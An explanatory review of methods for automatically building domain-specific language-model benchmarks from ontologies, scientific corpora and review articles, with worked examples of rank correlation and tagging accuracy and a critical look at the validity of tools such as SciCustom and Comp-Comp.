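# Generating domain-specific tests for language models from ontologies and scientific literature, and whether the tests are valid

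## What a generated domain benchmark is and how its validity is judged

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and users compare models by their scores on the same set. The best-known benchmarks cover broad subjects, such as university science as a whole, and a high score on one is weak evidence that a model will do well in a narrow field. A generated domain benchmark is a test for one such field that a program assembles, with experts writing few or none of the questions.

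A chemist who wants a language model's help with pericyclic reactions needs to know which model handles them best. In these reactions, electrons shift around a closed ring of atoms in a single step, and the shape of the product depends on the symmetry of the electron orbitals and on whether heat or light drives the reaction. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no existing benchmark that isolates this class of reactions, so they had their software assemble one. Many other topics also lack a benchmark, and nobody is going to pay specialists to write a test for each.

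An item is a test question with its answer options and its answer key, the option that the benchmark counts as correct. If the key is wrong, the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. For example, an item might ask which of these is a pericyclic reaction: the Diels–Alder reaction, the nitration of benzene, the Fischer esterification or the hydrolysis of an amide. The key is the Diels–Alder reaction, in which a chain of four carbon atoms joins with a partner that has two to form a six-membered ring. The other three options are distractors, wrong options that should look plausible to anyone who does not know the subject.

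A program can draw its test items from a corpus or an ontology. A corpus is a large collection of texts, or of ready-made questions and answers. An ontology is a formal catalogue of a field's concepts and the relations between them, and its formal statements are called axioms. In an ontology of organic chemistry, one axiom might be that a Diels–Alder reaction is a kind of cycloaddition, and another that a cycloaddition is a kind of pericyclic reaction. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows logically from the axioms, would infer that a Diels–Alder reaction is a kind of pericyclic reaction, even if nobody had entered that fact.

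### Three routes to an item

A program could obtain the Diels–Alder item by selection. It searches a corpus for a question already asked and answered in an exam or dataset, and classifies it under the topic. Gu and colleagues do this by using ontology concepts as labels to sort existing questions, and a language model adds the distractors.

A language model could also write the item from a document. For example, it could read a paper on cycloadditions and use it to write the question, the correct answer and the distractors.

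The program could also derive the item from axioms. It inserts a concept into a question template ("Which of these is a kind of ...?"), takes the correct answer from what the reasoner has proved, and picks distractors from elsewhere in the catalogue.

These routes have different weaknesses. A selected question and its answer may have been in a model's training data. A newly written question largely avoids that problem, but its answer key is only as accurate as the way the writing model interpreted the paper. A derived question's key follows from the ontology, so any error in the key comes from the ontology or the program. However, derived questions can cover only what the ontology's builders chose to include.

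### Question generation for teaching

Generating tests from ontologies predates today's language models. It developed in education, where teachers need many multiple-choice questions and good ones take a long time to write. *Towards automatic generation of e-assessment using semantic web technologies*, by Cubric and Tosic, traces the early work to a 2003 system by Chung, Niemi and Bewley that helped test writers fill in an ontology of assessments. Holohan and colleagues generated slide shows and simple tests in 2005 and database exercises in 2006. *Automatic Generation of Multiple Choice Questions from Domain Ontologies*, by Papasalouros, Kanaris and Kotis (2008), then set out strategies for ontologies on any subject. These strategies are based on two simple patterns: a thing belongs to a class (Lisbon is a capital), or one thing is related to another (Lisbon is the capital of Portugal).

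The generated sentences were often ungrammatical. Cubric and Tosic avoided this by using question templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the concept. They also used the short descriptions that many ontologies attach to their concepts, including to choose distractors. Their program looks for concepts whose descriptions closely resemble the key's, on the assumption that similar distractors make an item harder. They illustrated the method with examples from a prototype but did not try the items on students.

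In the same years, others generated questions from text. *A computer-aided environment for generating multiple-choice test items* (Mitkov, An Ha and Karamanis, 2006) described a system that picks out the important concepts in an electronic document and turns sentences into questions about them, with the help of corpora and ontologies. The system is a forerunner of today's practice of having a language model write questions from papers, but it used grammatical analysis instead of a language model.

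The number and kinds of questions an ontology yields depend on what its builders put into it. Alkhuzaey, Grasso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Fitness of Ontologies for the Task of Question Generation*, applied the same set of templates to three ontologies. A geography ontology with 3,573 axioms gave 3,482 questions, of which 2,044 asked for a single property of a single entity. No question asked about a definition, because the ontology had no descriptions that the templates could use. An ontology of the solar system had only 328 axioms and gave 242 questions, but these covered all six question types. An ontology of African wildlife, which describes kinds of animals and plants but lists no individuals, gave 40. A large set of questions can therefore cover the question types very unevenly. Alkhuzaey and colleagues also report a long-standing criticism that researchers in the field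 often built a small ontology just for their experiment, and that results from such ontologies may not carry over to those in real use.

Testing models instead of students required few new techniques. Ferreira, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2024), in *Towards Automated Evaluation of Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models*, combined documents with a knowledge graph, a store of simple facts such as "Australia, retirement age, 67". They used the documents to choose what to ask about and took the answers from the graph (Wikidata, which volunteers edit). For finance, their program picked the 200 most frequent entities in 25,000 sentences of news and kept the properties of those entities that a classifier labelled as financial, which yielded 1,115 facts. A language model turned each fact into a sentence with the answer missing, for the tested model to complete.

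Some of the entities and properties chosen for questions were unsuitable. One of the ten most frequent entities was China, a municipality in Mexico, presumably because the program that links names to entities confused it with the country. One property accepted as financial was a company's identification number on the job site Indeed. A question about either could have a correct answer key and still not measure a model's understanding of finance.

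### What a valid test is

*Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) follows the joint standards of three professional associations in educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. On this view, no test is valid in itself. A generated benchmark on pericyclic reactions might be good enough to pick the most promising of ten models but inadequate for deciding whether any of them should plan a synthesis unsupervised.

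A construct is what a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly; skill with pericyclic reactions can only be inferred from performance on tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a language model benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together stand in for the construct. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

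**Content coverage** is how fully the items represent the construct. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the usual failure is to cover only the part that is easy to measure. A hundred items like the Diels–Alder one would test whether a model can label reactions, but not whether it can do what chemists find hard, such as predicting which form of the product appears under heat and which under light.

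Evidence for coverage consists of a written account of what the field contains and expert judgements of the items against that account. Sireci and Benítez describe an adult reading test for which experienced teachers rated more than 1,300 items on a six-point scale for how well each measured its objective. About 73% received a median rating of 4 or more, and the rest were sent for revision or removed from the item bank. Rating items individually is not quite enough, because every item can be relevant while the test omits whole parts of the field. In fuller studies, experts therefore also judge whether each objective has enough items. An ontology can help by supplying a list of topics to check the test against, but this check will miss any topic the ontology lacks.

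**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is the broadest of these terms, and evidence of content coverage counts towards it. Correlations between scores also count. Two tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). Sireci and Benítez report on 178 students who took two different examinations in both reading and mathematics. The two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67, while reading and mathematics correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50. If all the correlations had been near 0.7, that would have suggested that the tests in both subjects were measuring general scholastic ability.

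Strong language models tend to do well across benchmarks, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) warns that any two benchmarks will correlate for this reason alone unless the analysis controls for general strength. The effect should be largest when the models compared range from weak to strong. If a generated chemistry benchmark agrees with an expert one, it matters whether a general science or instruction-following test would have agreed just as well.

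Items can also require skills they are not meant to test. A question that gives molecules in an unusual notation, or requires a rigid answer format, tests whether a model can use that notation or format as well as whether it knows the chemistry. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately, so that a formatting failure is not mistaken for ignorance of the subject.

**Agreement with an outside criterion** means agreement with another measure that people already have reason to trust. It is called concurrent validity if both sets of results date from about the same time, and predictive validity if the criterion comes later. For generated benchmarks, the usual criterion is an expert-curated benchmark, a test whose items were written or selected by people with knowledge of the field. This evidence is easy to gather by running the same models on both tests and comparing their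 rankings. But this works only where experts have already made a test, which is where a generated one is least needed. Gu and colleagues had no such criterion for pericyclic reactions, and relied on one specialist's ratings of the material and the agreement they had found on other topics.

A more demanding criterion would be performance in the laboratory or the clinic. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts concepts from survey economics and frames the question for language models as whether a model's statements match its actions. High scores on questions about reactions are at best indirect evidence that a model will help someone run a reaction.

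The California State Personnel Board's summary of the testing standards defines **reliability** as the consistency of results when a test is repeated. *Validity Without Ground Truth* calls for stability across samples, reruns and model versions. A generated benchmark should also be consistent when the generator is rerun, so a second batch of items on the same topic should rank the models in much the same way as the first.

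Sampling error alone makes scores on small tests imprecise. If a model would get 70% right over an unlimited supply of similar items, its score on a random 100 of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Comparisons between models that answer the same 100 items are often a little more precise than this, because an easy or hard set of items tends to affect all their scores, but a gap of two or three points is still weak evidence of a real difference. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also found that 31% used items generated by language models and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

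High reliability does not make a test valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing much of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, questions about a Mexican municipality in a finance test would give very stable results but would not measure knowledge of finance.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Researchers usually report agreement between a generated benchmark and an expert-curated one as a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, not their scores. The example below uses five invented models and two invented tests.

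| Model | Expert test, % correct | Rank | Generated test, % correct | Rank | Rank difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 69 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 77 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 72 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 64 | 4 | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 58 | 5 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient works from the squared rank differences. For *n* models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

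The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's coefficient works from pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both tests put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Five models make ten pairs. The tests rank A and B in opposite orders, as they do A and C, but rank the other eight pairs in the same order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

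Both coefficients run from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical one, but they weight ranking errors differently. If the generated test had instead swapped A with B and D with E, there would still be two discordant pairs and τ would stay at 0.60, but the squared differences would add up to only 4 and ρ would rise to 0.80. Spearman's formula gives more weight to one large displacement than to two small ones. Kendall's τ also tends to be lower on the same data, so a τ of 0.6 in one study does not mean worse agreement than a ρ of 0.7 in another.

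Gu and colleagues compared how two expert-curated benchmarks in materials science ranked the same models, and found a ρ of 0.31 and a τ of 0.22 (using a version of Kendall's coefficient that allows for ties). A generated test that reproduced one expert ranking perfectly would therefore have scored only 0.31 against the other. They attribute the low agreement to the breadth of the field, which is plausible, but they ranked only ten models, and with so few the correlations could vary widely by chance.

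Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings correlate with any fixed ranking at a ρ of 0.70 or more. A benchmark that ranked five models at random would therefore reach 0.70 about 12% of the time. With ten models, about one random ranking in twenty reaches 0.56.

The coefficient can also be decent even when the generated test makes the one error that matters to the user. In the example, the generated test ranks B first, so a chemist who relied on it would choose B over A, even though A scores five points higher than B on the expert test. The generated test also puts A three points behind C. That gap is smaller than the standard error of a single score on a hundred items, but it still moves A down a full place in the ranking.

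## Sorting a scientific corpus into knowledge units

To build a pericyclic benchmark by selection, a program has to find the relevant questions among millions of others. A search for the word "pericyclic" would miss many of them, because a question about a Diels–Alder reaction need not contain the word. Gu and colleagues' software, SciCustom, therefore labels every question once, in advance, and reuses the labels for every later request. Each label is a knowledge unit, an ontology concept about as broad as a textbook chapter, and a question can have more than one. The method assumes that combining a few units can approximate almost any specialised topic. Drug discovery, for instance, draws on organic chemistry, molecular biology and pharmacology, and the same pharmacology questions can also be used in a test of clinical decision-making.

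### Choosing the units

For their ontologies, Gu and colleagues followed *Graphine* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a collection built to train models to write definitions of biomedical terms. Liu and colleagues took 499 graphs from three public ontology databases, merged those that appeared in more than one database, and dropped terms without a definition. That left 2,010,648 terms in 227 graphs, one per subdiscipline. In each graph, links run from a general term to more specific kinds of it. A term can have several parents, but the links never form a loop.

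SciCustom walks through each graph depth-first, following one branch down before trying the next. It turns back at any term with fewer than ten more specific terms below it. A language model labels each remaining term it reaches as too coarse, moderate or too fine. The program continues below a term that is too coarse, makes a moderate term a knowledge unit, and abandons the branch if a term is too fine. The walk produced 641 units, fewer than three per graph on average, and Gu and colleagues added one more for non-scientific questions.

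Pericyclic reactions were probably too narrow a topic to become a unit. When the researchers used SciCustom to build a benchmark on them, the highest-ranked units included "cyclization", "aromatic hydrocarbon" and "ring compound". A unit called "pericyclic reaction" would surely have ranked first. The benchmark therefore had to use questions from broader or neighbouring units.

The three-way label depends heavily on judgment. The model receives one criterion, that a moderate term should be about as broad as a chapter title in a textbook, and six examples:

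| Term | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| continuant | too coarse |
| occurrent | too coarse |
| anatomical entity | moderate |
| nuclear structure | moderate |
| b-lymphocyte | too fine |
| electronic file status | too fine |

The top two rows are easy to label. "Continuant" and "occurrent" are philosophical terms for things that persist and things that happen, and together they cover nearly everything. The middle of the table is more debatable, and another team could reasonably have swapped the labels for "anatomical entity" and B-lymphocytes. "Anatomical entity" covers every structure in the body, which is the subject of a whole textbook, and B-lymphocytes, the white blood cells that make antibodies, could fill a chapter in an immunology textbook.

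These choices limit what a user can ask for. Gu and colleagues give "ventricular septum", the wall between the lower chambers of the heart, as a keyword in the anatomical unit. If no narrower unit covers the heart, a test of heart anatomy starts from the same pool as a test on the bones of the foot. Once the model has labelled "b-lymphocyte" too fine, the walk never reaches anything below it on that branch.

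The prompt also gives the model only the term's name. In the prompt's explanation, "nuclear structure" means the structure of the cell nucleus, but a physicist would think of protons and neutrons. Graphine defines every term, and including the definitions would have settled such cases. Some units also seem too broad, since the prompt for a later step, in which models vote on the units relevant to a request, warns against "biological process" and "chemical entity" as overly generic. Gu and colleagues do not report checking the 641 units against real textbooks or repeating the labelling with a second model.

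Some units also overlap. For example, "aromatic hydrocarbon" and "ring compound" are both units, although every aromatic hydrocarbon is a ring compound. This could happen because the two terms come from different graphs, or because the walk continues below a moderate term, a case the published algorithm doesn't specify. Overlap helps by giving a question about benzene two chances of being found. But it also skews the selection, because SciCustom prioritizes questions that match more of the requested units, and a question can match two units by containing one idea.

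### Training the tagger

Labeling two million questions with a large model would be expensive, so Gu and colleagues trained a tagger, a small language model that only assigns units to questions. They started from Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and trained it on 50,000 synthetic and 30,000 real queries, using GPT-4o to prepare the data.

To create a synthetic query, the program picks between one and five units at random, collects all the terms below each unit in the ontology, and samples keywords from these terms. It then asks GPT-4o to play one of twenty scientific characters, such as a virologist or a geologist, and to write a query that contains the keywords and introduces no other scientific topic. Some prompts also ask for a long and complex query. The correct tags are the units that the program picked at the start, so nobody has to read the query to label it.

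Suppose the program picks "anatomical entity" and "ring compound", and draws the keywords "ventricular septum" and "naphthalene". GPT-4o, playing a pharmacologist, might write, "Can exposure to naphthalene during pregnancy affect how the ventricular septum forms?" The tagger then learns that the correct tags are "anatomical entity" and "ring compound". But naphthalene is also an aromatic hydrocarbon. That tag is missing only because the program did not pick it, so the training example penalises a tagger that correctly adds it.

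Another problem is that many of the keywords are phrases that hardly anyone would write in a question. Liu and colleagues found that their terms average 4.55 words, and their examples include "increased eye tumor incidence" and "estuarine tidal riverine open water pycnocline". A tagger can learn to recognise such phrases without learning much about how exam questions indicate their topics.

This is presumably why the training set also has 30,000 real queries, which Gu and colleagues sampled from existing datasets and labeled with a language model. They also added non-scientific queries so that the tagger would learn to distinguish them from scientific ones. However, the tags treated as correct for the real queries are only the language model's output, and Gu and colleagues don't report that anyone checked them by hand.

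The tagger receives the question but not the reference answer, which makes tagging harder when only the answer names the topic. For example, "What do chemists call the reaction that joins butadiene to ethylene?" is about the Diels–Alder reaction, but the tagger has to infer this from the two reactants.

### How accurate the tags are

Gu and colleagues tested the tagger on 1,000 new synthetic queries and reported its F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of the assigned tags that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct tags that the tagger assigned. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

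F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed).

If a question should have the tags "cyclization", "ring compound" and "aromatic hydrocarbon", but the tagger assigns "ring compound", "aromatic hydrocarbon" and "anatomical entity", then two tags are correct, one is wrong and one is missing. The F1 score is 4/6, or 0.67.

With many units, there are two ways to average. Macro F1 is the average of the separate scores for each unit, so a rare unit counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the tags first, so common units dominate. An invented case with two units shows how far apart they can be:

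| Unit | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Rare | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 92 | 13 | 13 | 0.88 |

Macro F1 is (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, while micro F1 is 0.88.

The tagger's macro F1 was 75.2% and its micro F1 78.6%. Because the program picked units at random, none were rare in the test, so the closeness of the two scores doesn't show that the tagger handles rare units almost as well as common ones. The test also had very little data on each unit. If each query was equally likely to have one, two, three, four or five units, the whole test contained about 3,000 correct tags, or fewer than five per unit.

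The scoring was lenient. A predicted tag counted as correct if its spelling was more than 85% similar to that of any correct tag, measured by the number of letters inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. This is reasonable for plurals and typing errors, but it would also accept real mistakes. "Organic compound" and "inorganic compound" differ by two of their combined 34 characters, which makes them 94% similar, so if both are units, the tagger could confuse them without lowering its score. The test also doesn't show whether a misspelt tag works in practice, since SciCustom finds questions by matching their tags with the requested units.

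A more basic weakness is that the same generator produced the test queries and most of the training queries. The test queries contain the ontology's own terms, so a tagger could do well by memorising which term belongs to which unit, and it might do considerably worse on real questions. However, because the labels are incomplete, as with naphthalene, some tags scored as wrong were probably right. A few hundred real exam questions, tagged by chemists and doctors, would have been far more informative than 1,000 synthetic ones. The closest available evidence is a check at the end of the pipeline, where three master's students judged 70% of a sample of 50 chemistry questions relevant to the requested topic, but that figure combines the tagger's errors with those of every later step.

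Tagging errors can remove relevant questions from a benchmark or let in irrelevant ones. A question becomes a candidate if it shares at least one tag with the requested units. For example, "What forms when cyclopentadiene reacts with maleic anhydride?" is a standard Diels–Alder question that should have the tags "cyclization" and "ring compound". If the tagger misses one of them, the question stays in the pool but moves down the list. If it misses both and assigns no other requested unit, the question is excluded, and no later step can restore it. The tagger might also assign "ring compound" to "How does a ring chromosome form?" because of the word "ring", which would put a genetics question into the chemistry pool. The later relevance cutoff could remove it, but models inspect only a few of the candidates to set that cutoff.

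The missed questions are unlikely to be a random sample. If precision and recall are equal, the micro F1 implies that the tagger finds each correct tag 78.6% of the time. If its misses are also independent, it misses a question with one relevant tag 21% of the time, but a question with two only about 5% of the time. The pool therefore favours questions whose topic is recognisable in several ways over those that treat it in an unusual way.

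A question can be correctly tagged and still be useless for a test. Aspirin contains a benzene ring, so "Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit?" could properly have the tag "ring compound", but the question has nothing to do with pericyclic reactions.

### What the corpus contains

SciCustom's corpus contains 2,000,367 questions, each with a reference answer. Gu and colleagues pooled them from nine sources: SciRIFF, SciInstruct, Mol-Instructions, MultiMedQA, SciEval, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IfBench and SimpleQA. These are existing benchmarks and instruction-tuning datasets (collections of tasks with example responses, which developers use to train models). The corpus therefore consists largely of material that others had already turned into questions or tasks, rather than raw scientific papers. Reusing this material supplies the reference answers but carries the usual risk of contamination.

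Two of the nine sources are not specific to science. IfBench tests whether a model follows instructions, and SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers on many subjects. Much of this material presumably ends up in the non-scientific unit.

Gu and colleagues do not break the total down by source, but Mol-Instructions may well be the largest. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2023) report 2,043,587 instructions in *Mol-Instructions*, which is more than SciCustom's whole corpus, so Gu and colleagues cannot have used all of them. The three components that Fang and colleagues describe contain only about 706,000 instructions, with 505,000 on proteins, 148,400 on small molecules and 53,000 on biomedical text. If SciCustom includes those, protein tasks alone make up a quarter of its corpus.

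Many of these tasks don't resemble exam questions. Typically, a person wrote a description of the task, GPT-3.5 rephrased it in many ways, and a program filled in records from a database of molecules or proteins. The model might have to predict a protein's function from its amino acid sequence, or design a sequence from a list of properties. Molecules are written in SELFIES, a notation in which any string of symbols stands for a valid molecule. Such questions contain few ordinary words that a tagger could use to infer a topic.

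GPT-3.5 also wrote some of the questions and answers in Mol-Instructions from the abstracts of biomedical papers. In their abstract, Gu and colleagues describe SciCustom as needing no synthetic question generation. That is true of its own steps, but the corpus can still contain synthetic questions.

For *SciInstruct*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 257,143 human-written questions from textbooks, problem sets and websites. Most had an answer but no worked solution, so GPT-4 wrote the solutions. When GPT-4 judged a solution wrong, it analysed the error and tried again, and in the last round it received the true answer as a hint. Zhang and colleagues warn that scanning may have left some questions and solutions incomplete. They trained a classifier to filter out bad examples, and kept 254,051.

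*SciRIFF* (2024) has 137,000 examples of 54 tasks on research literature, such as summarising a text, extracting information from it or checking a claim. The inputs are long and often contain what a model needs to answer, so these tasks test reading more than knowledge of chemistry.

A knowledge unit records a question's topic but not the skill needed to answer it. An exam question about enzymes, a request to summarise a paper on enzymes and a request to design an enzyme could all be tagged with the same unit. Two benchmarks with identical tags could therefore measure quite different abilities, depending on where their questions came from.

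### Missing subjects and sparse units

The ontologies mainly cover biomedicine and chemistry, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and theoretical physics are missing. But the corpus contains plenty of mathematics. Just over half of the 254,051 examples in SciInstruct are mathematics problems (89,934) or proofs (40,248) in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One of the proofs shows that the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. If SciCustom's corpus includes it, the tagger can only assign it to an unsuitable scientific unit or label it non-scientific.

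A user might not notice the gap. SciCustom takes the ten highest-ranked units for any request, so a request for number theory would still produce ten units, however poor the match. The software would be safer if it reported when it has no suitable unit. Materials science may be a milder case of the same problem. Gu and colleagues attribute their weak results there to the breadth of the field, but ontologies built mostly for biomedicine could also have contributed.

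Other units have few questions. Gu and colleagues concede this too, and note that one can find such units by counting tags, but they publish no counts. If every question had exactly one tag, the mean would be about 3,100 questions per unit. The real distribution is probably very uneven, because so many questions are about proteins.

Tagging errors also do the most damage in sparse units. A unit might have only 20 questions in the corpus that truly belong to it. If the tagger wrongly assigned that unit to just one in every 100,000 of the other questions, it would add another 20, and half of the unit's questions would be off-topic. The synthetic test could not reveal this because every unit in it was about equally common. This problem would most affect users with unusual requests, for whom SciCustom is supposed to be most useful.

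### Units from review articles and keywords

Units can come from review articles as well as ontologies. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) used reviews as their source of concepts in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, a study of how often models make false scientific statements. They started with five broad domains from the taxonomy of the Open Research Knowledge Graph, a structured database of research: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. For every domain except arts and humanities, they searched a large corpus of papers for open-access reviews with more than 100 citations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to identify the main concept of each review from its title and abstract. One of the researchers then removed repeated concepts, opinion pieces and "surveys"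 that were actually questionnaires.

This gave 500 concepts per domain. Each became a prompt for a 200-word paragraph, so the concepts served as test topics, not as labels for existing questions. Reviews have clear advantages as a source of units, though. Mathematics and engineering are included. If enough researchers have cited a review of a topic, the topic probably matters to the field, and answers can be checked against the review.

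The drawbacks are that the list is flat, with no hierarchy, and biased towards subjects that people write reviews about. The search found too few reviews in the humanities, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues sampled articles from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead, and their "arts and humanities" domain is in practice philosophy. They also excluded papers that spanned more than one domain, to keep the comparison between domains clean. That makes sense for their study, but a benchmark builder who did the same would lose many of the interdisciplinary topics that SciCustom's combinations of units are meant to capture.

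Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, went further and used no language model to write or label anything. They worked with research papers in artificial intelligence, the physics of society, population biology and economics. Their program finds phrases of two to seven words that recur in the abstracts, and removes stopwords and generic academic words such as "framework". It then trims the list to about 300 keywords per field, keeping a balance of shorter and longer phrases, and merges phrases with nearly the same meaning, as measured by a small model that turns text into vectors. The keywords include "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning" for artificial intelligence, and "phylogenetic tree" and "disease spread" for population biology.

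To turn each keyword into test items, the program collects related sentences from the full papers and looks for words that are typical of them. It cuts a sentence off just before such a word, and the tested model has to continue it. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "the use of an Experience", and the missing word is "Replay" (experience replay is a technique for reusing past data). Each keyword has 50 such prompts in each of two versions, one favouring frequent words and the other favouring words distinctive of the keyword.

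The score is the position of the correct word in the model's ranking of possible continuations. The rank is 1 if the model gives "Replay" the highest probability, and 41 if it gives 40 others a higher probability. If a word has several tokens, the program averages their ranks. Sharma and colleagues then discard the highest and lowest fifth of all ranks, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average.

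The validation used 281 similar prompts taken by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six models, average ranks on the textbook test and the generated test had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because six models are few, the two tests share an unusual format, and differences in general strength could account for much of the correlation. For the other three fields, the comparison instead used prompts that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from keywords chosen by the program itself, so bad keywords could have affected both sides.

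A second experiment controls better for a model's general strength. The researchers further trained copies of a single model, Llama-2-7B, on papers from different fields. Copies trained on fields close to artificial intelligence, such as computational linguistics, did better on the artificial intelligence test than copies trained on materials science. All the copies started out equally capable, so the difference is good evidence that test scores depend on knowledge of the field.

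Completing "experience replay", however, shows only that a model knows the field's vocabulary, and one of the published items requires only the name of a method, DeepLIFT. The test also needs the model's full ranking of possible next words, which companies rarely provide for closed models, and the models in the study had at most eight billion parameters. The keyword method is more widely useful for finding knowledge units than for testing models. It works in any field with enough text, including those without an ontology, and picks up new topics as soon as researchers write about them.

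### Comp-Comp and the case against more data

SciCustom collects as many questions as possible and thins them out later. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, argue that adding data is often the wrong principle. Their method, Comp-Comp, aims for comprehensiveness (covering the whole field) and compactness (little repetition). Adding a thousand questions on a topic that already has a thousand barely improves coverage and gives that topic more weight in the total score.

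Comp-Comp has no named units. It converts every document and question into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and estimates how densely they fill each region of the resulting space. For a set of *m* vectors *x*ᵢ, the density at a point *d* is

*f*(*d*) = (1/*mh*) Σ exp(−‖*d* − *x*ᵢ‖² / 2*h*²),

where *h* controls how far the influence of each text extends. The program then compares the density of the documents with that of the questions by taking the logarithm of their ratio. Where the documents have a density of 0.6 and the questions 0.2, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm about 1.1. A high value marks a gap, and the program generates new questions from the documents in that region. It also limits repetition among the documents, by adding a new batch only if its distribution has a low correlation with that of the documents already there.

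Chen and colleagues used Comp-Comp to build a benchmark of 24,883 questions about one university's staff, courses and departments. They also applied its filter to existing tests. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it reduced 1,273 questions to 28, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.4% to 78.6%. A higher score does not make a test better, although the researchers count this as a success. The rise is also too small, with only 28 questions, to show that the test became easier. The model got 22 right, compared with about 19 expected at its original accuracy, and the standard error at that size is nearly nine percentage points. On PubMedQA, another medical set, the same model scored 46% on all 1,000 questions, 43% on a selection of 14 and 59% on a selection of 29.

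Users need to know whether a small set ranks models in the same order as the full one, and a test of a single model cannot show this. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing five models on open-ended questions from the university benchmark. When they cut the 24,591 questions to 424, the order of the five models stayed the same. With 1,189 questions, only the two weakest models changed places, and they had scored nearly the same on the full set. This supports the claim that much of the full set was redundant, at least for distinguishing models that differ widely.

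Chen and colleagues also claim that scores fell by 13.5% on the smaller set because the full set had inflated them with too many questions on topics the models knew. The 13.5% is an average over the five models. The two weakest lost around 30% each, while the other three changed by less than 6%, and one of those improved slightly. General inflation would be an unlikely explanation for such uneven changes.

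These scores measure how much a model's wording overlaps with a reference answer, not whether the answer is correct. Five experts rated a sample of answers and sometimes disagreed with the scores. Giving Llama-3-8B access to relevant documents raised its overlap score from 0.19 to 0.35, but the experts' average rating for correctness fell from 3.53 to 3.27 out of 5.

The argument about redundancy applies to SciCustom even if the evidence for Comp-Comp is thin. How many questions SciCustom has on a topic depends on what earlier researchers found easy to produce, and half a million protein tasks are easy to produce from a database. Pooling benchmarks can still help, though. The four medical benchmarks that Chen and colleagues mapped each occupied a largely separate region, so together they cover more of medicine than any one of them does.

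An even spread may not be the right target either. A region of the map can be large because people phrase the same idea in many ways, and a small region can contain what practitioners most need to know. Chen and colleagues recommend Comp-Comp mainly for closed domains, such as a single university, where one can collect nearly all the relevant text. In an open field like organic chemistry, the program can find gaps only relative to the documents it already has.

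## Choosing the questions by model voting

Once its corpus is tagged, SciCustom chooses questions for each request by multi-model voting, which combines separate judgments from several models. If a chemist asks for a benchmark on pericyclic reactions, Gu and colleagues use three language models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to rank the knowledge units by relevance. The software lists every question tagged with at least one of the ten top-ranked units. The same three models then vote on a few of these questions to decide where to cut the list, and a statistical procedure picks 100 questions from those that remain.

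### Ranking the units

Each model receives a description of the requirement and a list of the units, starting with those that label the fewest questions. It returns up to 100 units in order of relevance. When two units seem equally relevant, the prompt tells the model to prefer the narrower and rarer one. The software averages each unit's positions in the three lists and keeps the ten units with the lowest averages.

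In this invented example, there are only four units and the software keeps three:

| Unit | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyclization | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| aromatic hydrocarbon | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 |
| ring compound | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| chemical entity | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

"Chemical entity" drops out, as it should, because nearly every chemistry question is about one.

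A single unusual vote can change an average a lot. If Gemini had ranked "aromatic hydrocarbon" 40th on a longer list, that unit's average rank would have been 14.3, probably too high for the final ten, even though the other two models ranked it first and second. Its median rank would still have been 2. A model can also leave a unit off its list, and Gu and colleagues do not specify what position the software then assigns.

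The preference for rare units has a cost too, because it steers the models towards the labels that tagging errors damage most.

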